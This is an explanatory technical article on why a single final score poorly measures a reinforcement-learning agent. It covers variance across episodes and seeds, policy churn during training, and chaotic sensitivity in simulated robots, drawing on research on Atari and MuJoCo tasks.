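# Why a final game score is an unreliable measure of a reinforcement-learning agent

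## What a game score measures and what it is used to judge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Researchers usually judge a trained agent by the total reward it collects, which in a game is normally the score. They compare learning algorithms by the scores of the agents each one produces, and they often decide from its score whether a particular agent is good enough to use.

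### Agents, episodes and returns

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library of standard tasks, including a toy game called Cliff Walking that illustrates the basic terms. A character has to cross a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and a cliff fills the bottom row between them. The state is the square the character is on, and the actions are steps in four directions. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a step onto the cliff gives −100 and sends the character back to the start. An episode is one play from start to end, and the return is the total reward collected in it. The shortest route follows the cliff edge and takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. A detour along the top row takes 17 steps, for a return of −17.

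The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function π from the agent's state to an action, a = π(s). Other policies give a probability for each action. For Cliff Walking, the policy could be a table with one entry per square. Video games have far too many states for a table, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, so most current agents use a neural network. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ, determine the policy completely.

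Chance often plays a part in an episode. Suppose that wind blows along the cliff edge, and that in one game out of 26 a gust pushes the character over on its fifth move. An agent that walks the edge now scores −13 in most games and −117 in the unlucky one: four moves, the fall, and the 13 moves of a second attempt. Its policy is the same in every game. The expected return is the average over all such chance events, and *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) defines it as a plain sum of rewards up to the end of the episode. With the weights made explicit, the formula is

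J(θ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, n is the last step of the episode, and E is the average over everything random when the policy with weights θ plays. For the agent on the cliff edge, J(θ) = (25 × −13 − 117) / 26 = −17. The agent that takes the detour, sheltered from the wind, never falls, but its expected return is also −17.

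Training changes the weights in many small steps. The agent plays, the algorithm records what happened, and an update shifts the weights in a direction that should raise future returns. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, write one update of the weights θ as θₜ₊₁ = u(θₜ, Xₜ), where u is the update rule and Xₜ is whatever is random in that step, such as which stored experiences the algorithm samples. The initial weights are usually also random. A training seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so two runs of the same algorithm with different seeds pass through and end at different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of a run.

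### Three quantities under one name

"The score" can mean the return of a single episode, the expected return J(θ) of one set of weights, or the distribution of expected returns that an algorithm produces over many training runs. The three are easy to confuse because all are measured in points.

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured how far the scores of single episodes can be from the average. They trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using 10 seeds each, and then had every trained agent play 100 games. For one algorithm on Breakout, the mean was 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2, but individual scores covered nearly the entire range possible in the first level. On Q\*bert, agents trained with another algorithm had scores in two clusters, and the mean of about 2,425 fell between them, among the least frequent scores. A small standard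 error therefore means only that J(θ) is well estimated, and the next game's score may still be far from it. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, likewise criticize evaluation in general because expected return leaves out how widely one policy's results vary between episodes.

Variation between training runs is separate from variation between episodes of a fixed policy. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) treat each run as one sample from the algorithm's performance distribution, and they warn that the mean of that distribution may not match any actual agent. For one well-known algorithm on a simple driving task, the average return was about −425, while the most likely result was about −450. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure the two kinds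 of variation separately, and also measure swings over time within a run.

Playing more test games with the same agent gives a more precise estimate of its J(θ) but adds almost nothing to what is known about the algorithm. Learning more about the algorithm requires more training runs, since thirty games played by three agents are still only three samples of it. Clary and colleagues also point out that, with only a few games per agent, ordinary variation between games can be mistaken for a difference between seeds.

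### Judging an algorithm and judging an agent

Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to an individual rat in a laboratory maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies of rat. A zoologist who times one rat learns something about that rat but very little about the subspecies. Someone choosing one animal for a job, however, cares about how that individual performs.

Scores in reinforcement learning are used to judge both algorithms and individual agents. A researcher who has modified an algorithm wants to know whether it is better than the old version, which depends on the agents it would tend to produce if others ran it again. The work of tuning the algorithm's settings matters too, and *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) argues that a measure of usability should include that time and effort. An engineer with a trained controller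 for a walking robot wants to know whether that particular agent is fit to use. The tuning is already done, and the other agents the algorithm might have produced are irrelevant, so the engineer needs to know how this one behaves, including when it performs badly.

Training twenty agents and keeping the best is a reasonable way to obtain one good agent, but the best agent's score is badly biased evidence about the algorithm. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, nevertheless found it "not uncommon" for papers to report only the top few of several runs. The best score probably also overstates how well that agent plays, because it is the highest of twenty noisy measurements. Clary and colleagues show that choosing by maximum score favours agents with highly variable results over agents that play well on average. Machado and colleagues recommend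 a second, independent evaluation of the top-scoring agent.

### Atari games and simulated robots

Most of the final scores discussed here come from two families of tasks. The first consists of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned into reinforcement-learning tasks in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. Their software emulates the console, sends the screen image to the agent and receives joystick movements in return. The reward at each step is usually the change in the game's score, so an episode's return, the sum of its rewards, is the final score.

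The other family consists of simulated robots. MuJoCo is a physics engine, and Gymnasium includes eleven robot-control tasks that run on it. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) describes the best-known ones: Hopper is a one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling, Walker2d has two legs, HalfCheetah is a flat, jointed runner, and Ant has four legs. Return in these tasks mostly reflects how far and how fast the robot moves. Brax, a newer simulator with similar robots, runs on the parallel chips common in machine learning, which makes very large numbers of test episodes practical. It offers several physics back-ends, and *SPO* (2024) cautions that results from different ones are not comparable.

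*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the paper on Gymnasium's predecessor, defines final performance as the average reward per episode after learning is complete. Researchers have computed it in several ways. Some stop the learning and then play test games. Others average the last episodes of training, as Machado and colleagues advise, because an agent then has to play well while it is still learning. Others test the agent at intervals and report the best checkpoint, a practice that goes back to an influential Atari agent of 2015. Machado and colleagues show the problem with this practice using the game Centipede, where one algorithm reached a high score early and then lost the ability to do so. A table of best scores would hide that loss. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) reports test scores averaged over the last rounds of training, and *Deep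 Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports scores from a fixed number of test games played after training.

| Source | Tasks | What the reported number averages |
|---|---|---|
| Bellemare and colleagues | Atari | 500 games after learning stops, in each of 30 training runs |
| Henderson and colleagues | MuJoCo | The last 100 episodes after 2 million steps of training, over 5 runs |
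| Machado and colleagues | Atari | The last 100 training episodes, at four points up to 200 million frames |
| *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* | Atari | The last 10 of 200 rounds of training, over 5 seeds |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* | Atari | 10 games for each of 3 seeds |

Studies use few runs largely because each run takes so much computation. Machado and colleagues estimate that the customary 200 million frames of one Atari game correspond to about 38 days of play at normal speed, and a full study repeats this for dozens of games.

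The number of games also explains the appeal of a single figure. Sixty learning curves are hard to print and harder to compare, and a public scoreboard needs something to sort by. Since raw points differ from game to game, authors commonly rescale them to a human-normalised score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

On the human-normalised scale, 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human reference player. *GDI* (2021) notes that this scale lets researchers summarise the whole Atari set in one number, but that the human reference is far from the best human play. The reference scores are still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a professional human at Pong, and 1.7 and 30.5 at Breakout. With these values, a perfect 21 at Pong becomes 1.18, while the Breakout mean of 209.3 reported by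 Clary and colleagues becomes 7.2. An average over games gives the Breakout result far more weight, even though the Pong score cannot be improved.

Even a well-measured score may not reflect how well an agent achieves the purpose of the task. Some Atari agents collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a human would consider the aim of the game. In Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best policy they tried was in effect to refuse to play, because this kept the agent from losing points.

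### The argument against relying on one final score

The case against the final score rests on four premises, and they do not all bear on the same question.

1. Small changes to the weights alter the agent's actions. All of a network's outputs depend on shared weights, so an update prompted by experience in some states also shifts the choices in others. This matters for comparing algorithms, because stopping a run one update later means testing a different policy. It matters for a particular agent if that agent will go on learning after its test.

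2. Altered actions can alter the whole episode. Each action helps to determine the next state, and every later action depends on where the agent then is. Rahn and colleagues compared simulated walkers one update away from the same weights and found almost identical gaits until one of them stumbled. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show that for certain classes of task the return can be an extremely jagged function of the policy. The premise bears on both questions, since it adds noise to any comparison of algorithms and means that a rare misstep can ruin an otherwise capable agent.

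3. The weights at the end of training are one draw among many. Another seed would have led elsewhere, and so would the same run stopped slightly earlier. This is chiefly a problem for judging algorithms. Once an engineer has frozen an agent's weights, further test episodes measure that agent directly, however lucky the draw was.

4. Equal scores do not imply equal behaviour. The two agents in the windy version of Cliff Walking have the same expected return, and one of them sometimes goes over the edge. Rahn and colleagues give a real case in Hopper: of two policies with similar returns, one hopped upright and steadily, and the other had a curved gait that was sometimes faster and more prone to failure. This bears mainly on whether a particular agent is fit to use.

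One final score is therefore weak evidence of an agent's quality, but the premises don't settle how weak. An update may change the action in a state where both choices are equally good, which does no harm, and an agent may recover from a bad move later in the episode. Large differences in score are still informative. An agent that averages 20 at Pong plays better than one that averages −20, and no plausible amount of noise would reverse that. The argument applies when the gap between two scores is about as large as the variation between runs or between neighbouring weights, so the size of that variation is the main thing to establish.

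Problems with the premises also need different remedies. More training runs and better statistics can correct for an unrepresentative sample, but they cannot reveal differences in behaviour that leave the return unchanged, because even an average of a thousand returns does not show how the agent obtained them.

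## How one training update changes an agent's choices

Many game-playing agents use a network to estimate a value for each available action. This action value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so when the top two values are close, a tiny change in the estimates can change which action it takes.

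### Two nearly equal actions

Suppose a network's value estimates in some state are 1.00 for "left" and 0.99 for "right". The agent goes left every time. One training update then lowers the estimate for left to 0.994 and raises the estimate for right to 0.996. Each estimate has changed by less than one per cent, but the agent now goes right every time. A far larger update that added 0.5 to both values would not have changed the choice, because the choice depends only on the difference between them.

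The difference between the highest and second-highest value in a state is the action gap, here 0.01. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that if an update moves each value by at most Λ, the greedy action can change only in states where the gap is 2Λ or less. The worst case is the one in the example, where the top value falls and the runner-up rises. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that even unbiased noise in the estimates makes the choice unstable when the gap is small.

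Small gaps are common because an action value covers the rest of the game, and a single step seldom decides much of that. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, cite an earlier measurement of an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest, whose average action value was 15 and whose average action gap was 0.04. In a state with those figures, lowering the best action's value and raising the second-best's by just over 0.02 each, or about one part in 750, would change the agent's choice.

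The agent switches abruptly because it chooses greedily. An agent can instead pick actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T), where a higher temperature T spreads the probability more evenly. With T = 0.1, the agent in the example goes left 52.5% of the time before the update and 49.5% after it. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) proves that raising T in proportion to the disagreement between two sets of values limits how far the two resulting policies can differ. The paper uses this to make separately trained agents behave alike, but the proof holds for any two sets of values in a state, including those before and after an update. Raising T also makes play more random, which can interfere with learning.

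### Measuring policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the preferred action switches during real training. For a single state, they compare the old policy π with the new policy π′ by their total variation distance:

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σₐ | π(a|s) − π′(a|s) |

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The sum counts all the probability that has moved, once where it left and once where it arrived, and the ½ corrects for the double count. For the greedy agent above, left goes from 1 to 0 and right from 0 to 1, so W = 1. For the agent that picks at random, W = 0.03. Policy churn is the average over states:

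W̄(π, π′) = E[ W(π, π′ | s) ], with s drawn from a distribution d

In the Atari experiments, d is the agent's store of past experience. For a greedy agent, W̄ is then the fraction of stored states in which the preferred action has changed.

Measuring churn requires almost nothing extra, because these agents already keep an older copy of their network, called the target network, to make learning more stable. Shortly after each refresh, the copy is exactly one update behind the current network, so comparing the two on the same batch of states gives the churn from that update.

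Schaul and colleagues did this on 15 Atari games, with three seeds per game, for two very different agents. One was DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, the deep Q-network that made Atari a standard test. The other was R2D2, a later agent with a memory of earlier frames.

| | DoubleDQN | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Feed-forward, 1.7 million weights | Recurrent, 5.5 million weights |
| Experience used per update | 32 steps of play | 2,560 steps of play |
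| Games played in parallel | 1 | 192 |
| States with a changed action per update | About 9% | About 6% |

These rates surprised people in the field. In an informal survey, Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000 with a median of 1,000, while the measured figure for DoubleDQN is about one.

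An agent like DQN performs some ten million updates, so at this rate its preferred action changes about a million times in the average state. By comparison, a small network learning to recognise handwritten digits changes its label for the average image only about ten times in its whole training. The agent's changes are probably spread very unevenly across states. In R2D2, the share of states where the preferred action differs from that of a given starting policy rises quickly over the first updates and then levels off, generally between 20% and 60%. It is little higher after 100 updates than after 20. This would happen if some states flipped back and forth while others stayed the same.

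### Why so many choices change

An update corrects the network on a small batch of experience, yet the preferred action changes in states outside the batch. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, show how. If an update corrects the value of action a in state s, the value of another action ā in another state s̄ shifts by approximately

ΔQ(s̄, ā) ≈ η · [ ∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a) ] · δ(s, a)

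where η is the step size and δ is the error under correction, the learning target minus the current estimate. The gradient ∇Q lists how strongly a value responds to each weight, so the product in brackets is large when the two values depend on the same weights in the same way. In a table with one entry per state and action, the product is zero and every correction stays where the algorithm made it. In a neural network it is rarely zero.

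Shared weights are not the only possible explanation, and Schaul and colleagues tested several others by removing one factor at a time.

In some Atari games, several joystick actions have the same effect, so many switches could be between these duplicates. When the researchers gave the agent all 18 joystick actions in every game, which creates many duplicates, churn hardly changed. They also tried giving the agent three copies of every action. If duplicates were the cause, the switches should have clustered among the copies, but they did not.

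Small action gaps do contribute to churn. Advantage Learning, an algorithm that widens the gaps by lowering the values of all but the best action, reduced churn substantially. For a given algorithm, churn was also lower where gaps were larger.

The researchers also tested whether churn occurs because the learning problem keeps changing. The experience an agent learns from changes as its policy changes, so they trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames, froze a copy of it to generate all further experience, and let a second copy continue learning from that experience. Churn stayed high. The learning targets also change, because they are partly built from the network's own estimates. Replacing them with the returns that the frozen policy had actually obtained also made little difference.

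The network itself had the largest effect on churn. When the researchers froze every layer except the last, so that each action value became a weighted sum of fixed features, churn fell sharply. Most of the difference was between training one layer and training more than one. In Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball, using a network instead of a table was also the factor most closely associated with churn, of those tested.

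Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn on this scale mostly requires both a non-linear network in which any update can affect every state and a noisy learning process, such as one with small batches or large steps. The digit classifier is also a deep network, and its low churn suggests that depth alone is not enough. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and although it fits the tests, it does not cover every case. Churn can occur even in a table of action values, when two actions have nearly equal values that are both still rising from a low starting point. If the algorithm updates them in turn, whichever it updated last can have the higher value.

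### Churn as a form of exploration

A learning agent has to try actions other than those it currently rates best, or it may never discover better ones. The usual method is to take a random action with a small probability ε, which is 0.01 for DoubleDQN after the early phase of training. Schaul and colleagues set ε to zero after that phase and found that the agent still learned well in many games. They then kept the random actions but had the agent choose its other actions with its target network, which changes only once every 120,000 frames, so most of the churn no longer affected its behaviour. This sometimes lowered performance. When they made both changes together, performance collapsed in most games.

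Churn may lead to better exploration than random actions do in some games. The next greedy action often undoes a random one, but a changed policy can act consistently over a longer stretch of play. Churn also tends to switch the agent to actions whose estimated values were already close to the highest, which helps in games where a bad move is fatal.

However, the agent needs much less churn than it has. Refreshing the acting network only about once every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, and Advantage Learning trained successfully with ε at zero despite its lower churn. The effect is not universal, since R2D2 without random actions appeared to explore poorly in half of the games.

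### Pong after the score stops moving

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side reaches 21 points. DoubleDQN learns to play it about as well as possible, and its score then stays flat. Schaul and colleagues found that each update still changed about 5% of the agent's preferred actions, so a flat score does not show that the agent's behaviour has settled.

Most of these changes must be harmless on average. Suppose a game involves 1,000 decisions, made in states that resemble those in the agent's store. One update would then alter about 50 decisions. If even one in 50 of those changes lost the agent a point, a typical update would lower its score by about a point per game, and a near-perfect score could not stay flat for long.

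Schaul and colleagues explain this with the null space of a policy, their term for the set of all policies with the same value as that policy in every state. Two policies in this set can differ in many of their actions. For example, a falling character may not respond to the joystick, and going up and then left can end in the same place as going left and then up. In Pong, the paddle's exact position matters little while the ball is travelling away, as long as the paddle is back in time.

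Catch is small enough to compute the true action values, so the researchers could check which states the changes occurred in. Over 1,000 training runs, churn late in training was concentrated in states where the true action gap was zero, typically with the ball still high above the paddle. The agent changed its action less and less often in states where the choice decided whether it caught the ball.

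No such check exists for Pong. Only up, down and staying still have any effect in the game, so switches between duplicate buttons would be harmless. R2D2's recorded switches in Pong do not show a pattern of switching between duplicates. This is indirect evidence about DoubleDQN on its plateau, but it suggests that many switches do move the paddle differently and are harmless only because the agent still reaches the ball.

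A flat score curve can also hide harm. Schaul and colleagues smooth their curves over 10 million frames, which covers about 625,000 policies at one update every 16 frames. If one update spoiled the agent's play and the next repaired it, the curve would look the same. An update could also reduce the agent's margin for error without lowering its score, because a ball returned off the edge of the paddle counts as much as one returned off the centre. The churn figure doesn't show how often either happens, since W is 1 whenever a greedy agent switches actions, whether the new action is just as good or loses the rally.

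Low churn doesn't prove that an agent plays well either. In the game Freeway, one of three DoubleDQN runs reached a high score, while the other two collapsed to zero and had much lower churn. In Pong, churn late in training did eventually decline when the researchers removed random actions.

A much simpler system also shows a steady total alongside changing choices. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) describes a controller that uses a table of action values to decide when an AI agent should consult a stronger model. On one benchmark, the controller's overall consultation rate stayed comparatively similar across three training seeds while its individual decisions continued to change.

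### Attempts to reduce churn

Tang and Berseth argue that churn harms training because the side effects of one update distort the next. Many algorithms train two networks, one that estimates values and one that chooses actions. An update to the value network also changes values outside the batch, and these changes affect how the policy network is trained. Updates to the policy network have side effects too, which change the actions whose values go into the value network's next learning targets. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect of churn.

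PPO, a widely used algorithm, limits how far each round of training may shift the probability of an action, but only for states in the current batch. In other states, churn can shift the probability by more than the limit, and nothing in the algorithm would detect this.

Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the usual training loss L. For a value network, the algorithm draws a second batch of experience, separate from the training batch, and minimises

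L(θₜ) + λ · average of [ Q(s̄, ā; θₜ) − Q(s̄, ā; θₜ₋₁) ]²

The average runs over the second batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CHAIN compares the current weights with the previous ones. Ideally the penalty would apply to the weights that the coming update will produce, but those do not exist yet. A similar penalty on the policy network directly reduces changes in its actions.

CHAIN lowered churn in DoubleDQN and raised its scores on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It also helped PPO on most simulated-robot tasks. The clearest printed results are for networks four times wider than usual, tested with six seeds. Their final return rose from 3,014 to 4,917 on Ant, from 2,998 to 4,831 on the two-legged Humanoid, and from 3,795 to 4,668 on Walker2d. But in one of six maze tasks learned from a fixed dataset, the average score fell from 30.3 to 26.7 with the policy penalty,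 a difference within the noise.

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to agents that face a sequence of tasks. Such agents often gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, a problem called plasticity loss. The researchers link this to the gradient products in the formula for ΔQ. As training goes on, the gradients for different states become more alike, so each correction affects other states more widely and churn grows, which makes later learning less stable.

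Their version, C-CHAIN, applies the penalty throughout the sequence. They tested it in 24 environments, 16 of them from ProcGen, a collection of games with generated levels, where each agent played five levels in turn. Summed over the 16 games, average returns were 101.8 with C-CHAIN and 55.0 with ordinary PPO. A PPO agent restarted from scratch at every new level reached 70.8, so C-CHAIN did more than prevent the damage done by earlier tasks. Other methods beat it in a few environments. In MountainCar, where an agent must explore a lot before it first succeeds, C-CHAIN started slowly but had the best overall average. Tang and colleagues suggest that reducing churn may have slowed the spread of exploratory behaviour, which would fit the results of Schaul and colleagues.

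These gains are good evidence that some churn harms learning, but they do not measure how much. Tang and colleagues show mathematically that the penalty both makes the gradients for different states less alike and adjusts the size of the ordinary training steps, so some of the improvement may come from better step sizes. Higher returns after training with CHAIN also don't show whether the 5% of choices that change in late Pong affect play.

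More recent work changes the network's design rather than the training loss. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* combines a fixed pathway with a learned one in each layer and proves that this puts an upper bound on churn. Nagarajan and colleagues add a final layer to DQN that lets all actions in a state share a baseline value, so the network can devote more of its capacity to the differences between actions. They trained DQN with and without this layer on 57 Atari games, with five seeds each. In a large majority of games, the layer increased the action gap relative to the average size of the values.

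Nagarajan and colleagues measured the gaps between action values but did not count how often the agent's chosen action switched after an update. The results with Advantage Learning make a drop in this switching, called churn, plausible. However, the new layer also produces much smaller action values, so a gap that is larger relative to those values can still be smaller in absolute terms. Whether fewer actions switch then depends on whether the side effects of each update also shrink.

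## How small differences in action grow over an episode

Many changed actions in Pong appear to be harmless because the paddle still gets back in time, but a walking robot has less room for error. If one policy sets a foot down slightly further forward than another, the body leans a little differently at the next step, and the policy responds with a different action. This feedback loop repeats for up to 1,000 steps in the usual robot tasks, so the effect of a small change in the weights depends largely on whether the loop shrinks small differences or enlarges them.

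### The Lyapunov exponent

Suppose the same policy controls two episodes that begin in almost the same state, a distance d₀ apart. In many systems the distance after t steps is roughly dₜ ≈ d₀ · e^(λt), and the rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is negative, the two episodes converge. If it is positive, they separate exponentially. The rate can depend on the direction of the initial difference, so Wang and colleagues use the maximal exponent, which belongs to the direction that grows fastest:

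λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (d₀ → 0) (1/t) · ln(dₜ / d₀)

The inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which a difference grows by a factor of about 2.7. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become practically useless. Measuring the starting state more precisely extends the period of useful prediction only slowly. With λ = 0.05, an error of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 184 steps, and a starting measurement ten times as precise adds only about 46 more.

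The exponent describes how the effect of a single disturbance to the state grows or shrinks. A change in the weights makes the policy act slightly differently in nearly every state, so it introduces new differences at each step, and each of these then grows or shrinks.

### A system with one weight

Wang and colleagues give an example simple enough to work out by hand. The state is a number between −1 and 1, the policy has a single weight θ, and the next state is θ times the current one, clipped to that range. The penalty at each step is the absolute value of the state, so the agent should bring the state to 0 and keep it there.

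When the state starts at 0.01, the first actions under θ = 0.99 and θ = 1.01 differ by only 0.0002. With θ = 0.99, the state shrinks by 1% per step and the total undiscounted cost approaches 1. With θ = 1.01, the state grows by 1% per step, reaches the limit of 1 after 463 steps and stays there, adding 1 to the total cost at each step.

| Length of episode | Total cost, θ = 0.99 | Total cost, θ = 1.00 | Total cost, θ = 1.01 |
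|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| 100 steps | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 steps | 1.0 | 10 | 636 |

The size of the change in θ matters less than where it happens. A change from 0.97 to 0.99 is just as large, but it raises the cost over 1,000 steps only from 0.33 to 1.0, because the state returns to 0 under both policies.

For an agent that starts exactly at 0, the Lyapunov exponent of this system is ln θ, which is about −0.01 for θ = 0.99 and +0.01 for θ = 1.01. If θ = 1.01 and the agent starts at 0.01, the state grows at that rate only until it reaches the limit of 1, where it stays, so the system is not chaotic. In a chaotic system, neighbouring episodes keep separating while their states remain within bounds, so the outcome looks random even though every step is deterministic.

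### When the landscape becomes jagged

The main theorem of Wang and colleagues concerns the discounted total cost of an endless episode, in which a discount factor γ below 1 multiplies the cost of step t by γᵗ. Discounting makes later steps count for less, while a positive exponent makes the differences at later steps larger. If λ is below −ln γ, discounting wins, and a small change in the starting state changes the total by at most a fixed multiple of its size. If λ is above −ln γ, the theorem guarantees only a weaker property, called Hölder continuity. For weights θ′ close to θ,

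| J(θ) − J(θ′) | ≤ C · ‖θ − θ′‖^α, with α = −ln γ / λ

where J is the discounted total and C is a constant. Since α is then below 1, the bound tightens slowly as the two sets of weights approach each other. For γ = 0.99 the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01. A system with λ = 0.02 has α of about one half, so making the change in the weights 100 times smaller makes the guaranteed limit on the change in J only 10 times smaller. Where no larger α holds, J has no slope at all, and its graph can be a fractal, which stays jagged however far one magnifies it.

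The theorem assumes that the policy is deterministic and that the states stay within a bounded region. It also assumes that the next state, the cost and the action each change by at most a fixed multiple of any small change in their inputs. Finally, it assumes that the distance between neighbouring episodes never exceeds a constant times d₀ · e^(λt). A greedy Atari agent switches abruptly between actions, which breaks the condition on actions, so the result is about tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control.

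Even there, the theorem allows for a jagged landscape but doesn't prove that one exists. If every state had the same cost, J would be flat no matter how chaotic the motion was. The clipped system shows, however, that no stronger guarantee is possible under these assumptions. Wang and colleagues expect fractal landscapes when diverging episodes have different costs and γ is close to 1.

Wang and colleagues point out that J is provably smooth if the number of steps is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. A final score is usually an undiscounted sum over at most a few thousand steps, so it need not be fractal in the strict sense.

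A smooth function can still be too steep for its smoothness to be useful in practice. In the clipped system, over 1,000 steps, raising θ from 1.004 to 1.005 raises the total cost from about 133 to about 275. The slope is finite, but anyone who tests weights 0.001 apart will see a jump. The sensitivity of the last state to the first grows like e^(λt), so each additional step can make the slope steeper.

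*Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2022) reports slopes of this kind in a simulated humanoid. The researchers varied one weight of a trained policy and plotted how the result of a 1,000-step episode changed. The curve was jagged, and the gradient had a norm above one million. Their simulator smooths the contact between foot and ground, but the episode ends early if the humanoid falls, which introduces jumps in the curve. When they plotted a 32-step objective instead, the curve looked smooth, probably in part because a learned estimate of later rewards replaces the rest of the episode.

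Wang and colleagues' experiments also show that the formal distinction matters little. They computed J from its first 1,000 terms, so it was a finite sum. For an inverted pendulum, the landscape was still smooth at steps of 10⁻⁷. For the acrobot, a double pendulum known for chaotic motion, it was rough at the same scale, with an estimated α of 0.43. The Hopper landscape was almost a straight line with γ = 0.8 and jagged with γ = 0.99. However, they drew the weights at random in all three tasks, so the plots do not describe trained agents.

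*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) offers an explanation for why training works on landscapes this rough. Many algorithms add random noise to the agent's actions during training, and averaging over that noise smooths the landscape enough to give it a usable slope. Too little noise leaves the landscape jagged, and too much can erase a narrow peak where the best policy lies. In a task where Hopper must stand, training failed at both extremes. Researchers often switch the noise off to evaluate a robot controller, which brings back the sharper landscape, so the test objective differs from the training objective.

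### Exponents of trained agents

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents for agents trained with three algorithms on seven simulated control tasks. They disturbed the state by 0.0001 and tracked how far the disturbed and undisturbed trajectories separated over 1,000 steps. When a controller took no action, the exponent was zero in every task. The trained policies changed the exponent, so the feedback between policy and body created or removed the instability.

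In simple tasks, such as moving a point to a target or balancing a pole on a cart, agents trained with the algorithms SAC and TD3 had negative exponents. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced agents with positive exponents. In one test, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made episodes visibly diverge after about 50 steps and led to noticeably different returns, even though the policy and the simulator were deterministic.

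The reward function partly explains why small differences grow in some tasks and not in others. In pole balancing, the agent earns reward for holding the whole system in one place, so a good policy corrects almost any disturbance. A walking reward typically depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the agent has no incentive to bring the legs back to a particular rhythm, and differences in their timing can grow.

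Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, tested this idea by training agents further with a different reward. They ran each trained agent from 128 starting states, kept the episode with the highest return, and then rewarded the agent for staying close to that episode in every observed dimension. On a humanoid walking task, the exponent of SAC agents fell from 0.192 to 0.003. By the formula for dₜ, a difference of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 48 steps with the old exponent, but would still be below 0.01 after 1,000 steps with the new one. The average return barely reflected this change, rising from 920 to 940. The method did not help PPO agents on a walking task, whose exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053 and whose return fell from 961 to 904, though with only three seeds neither change is clear.

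### Copying a walking robot

These exponents describe disturbances to the state. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied changes to the weights. To isolate the effect of single updates, they made the learning problem as easy as possible. They used behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions without using the reward. The expert was a reinforcement-learning agent trained to control Walker2d. They removed the randomness from its actions and recorded 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, using 900 for training and 100 to check the copy.

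The simulator was deterministic, and only the starting state varied. The imitator's network was larger than the expert's, so it had enough capacity to copy the expert. The researchers tested every checkpoint from the same 20 starting states. The one-step loss measures how far the imitator's actions are from the expert's in recorded states, and the return measures how well the imitator walks when its own actions determine which states it reaches.

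The one-step loss fell steadily through training, but the return swung widely. Even between consecutive updates, the return averaged over the 20 starting states could change by more than half of its maximum, while the loss moved by less than 1% of its range. The swings did not come from a few difficult starting states. At two checkpoints, Block and colleagues also tested 40,401 nearby policies along two directions that a training update might have taken. Policies that walked well were right next to policies that walked badly, even though the loss surface in that region was almost a flat plane.

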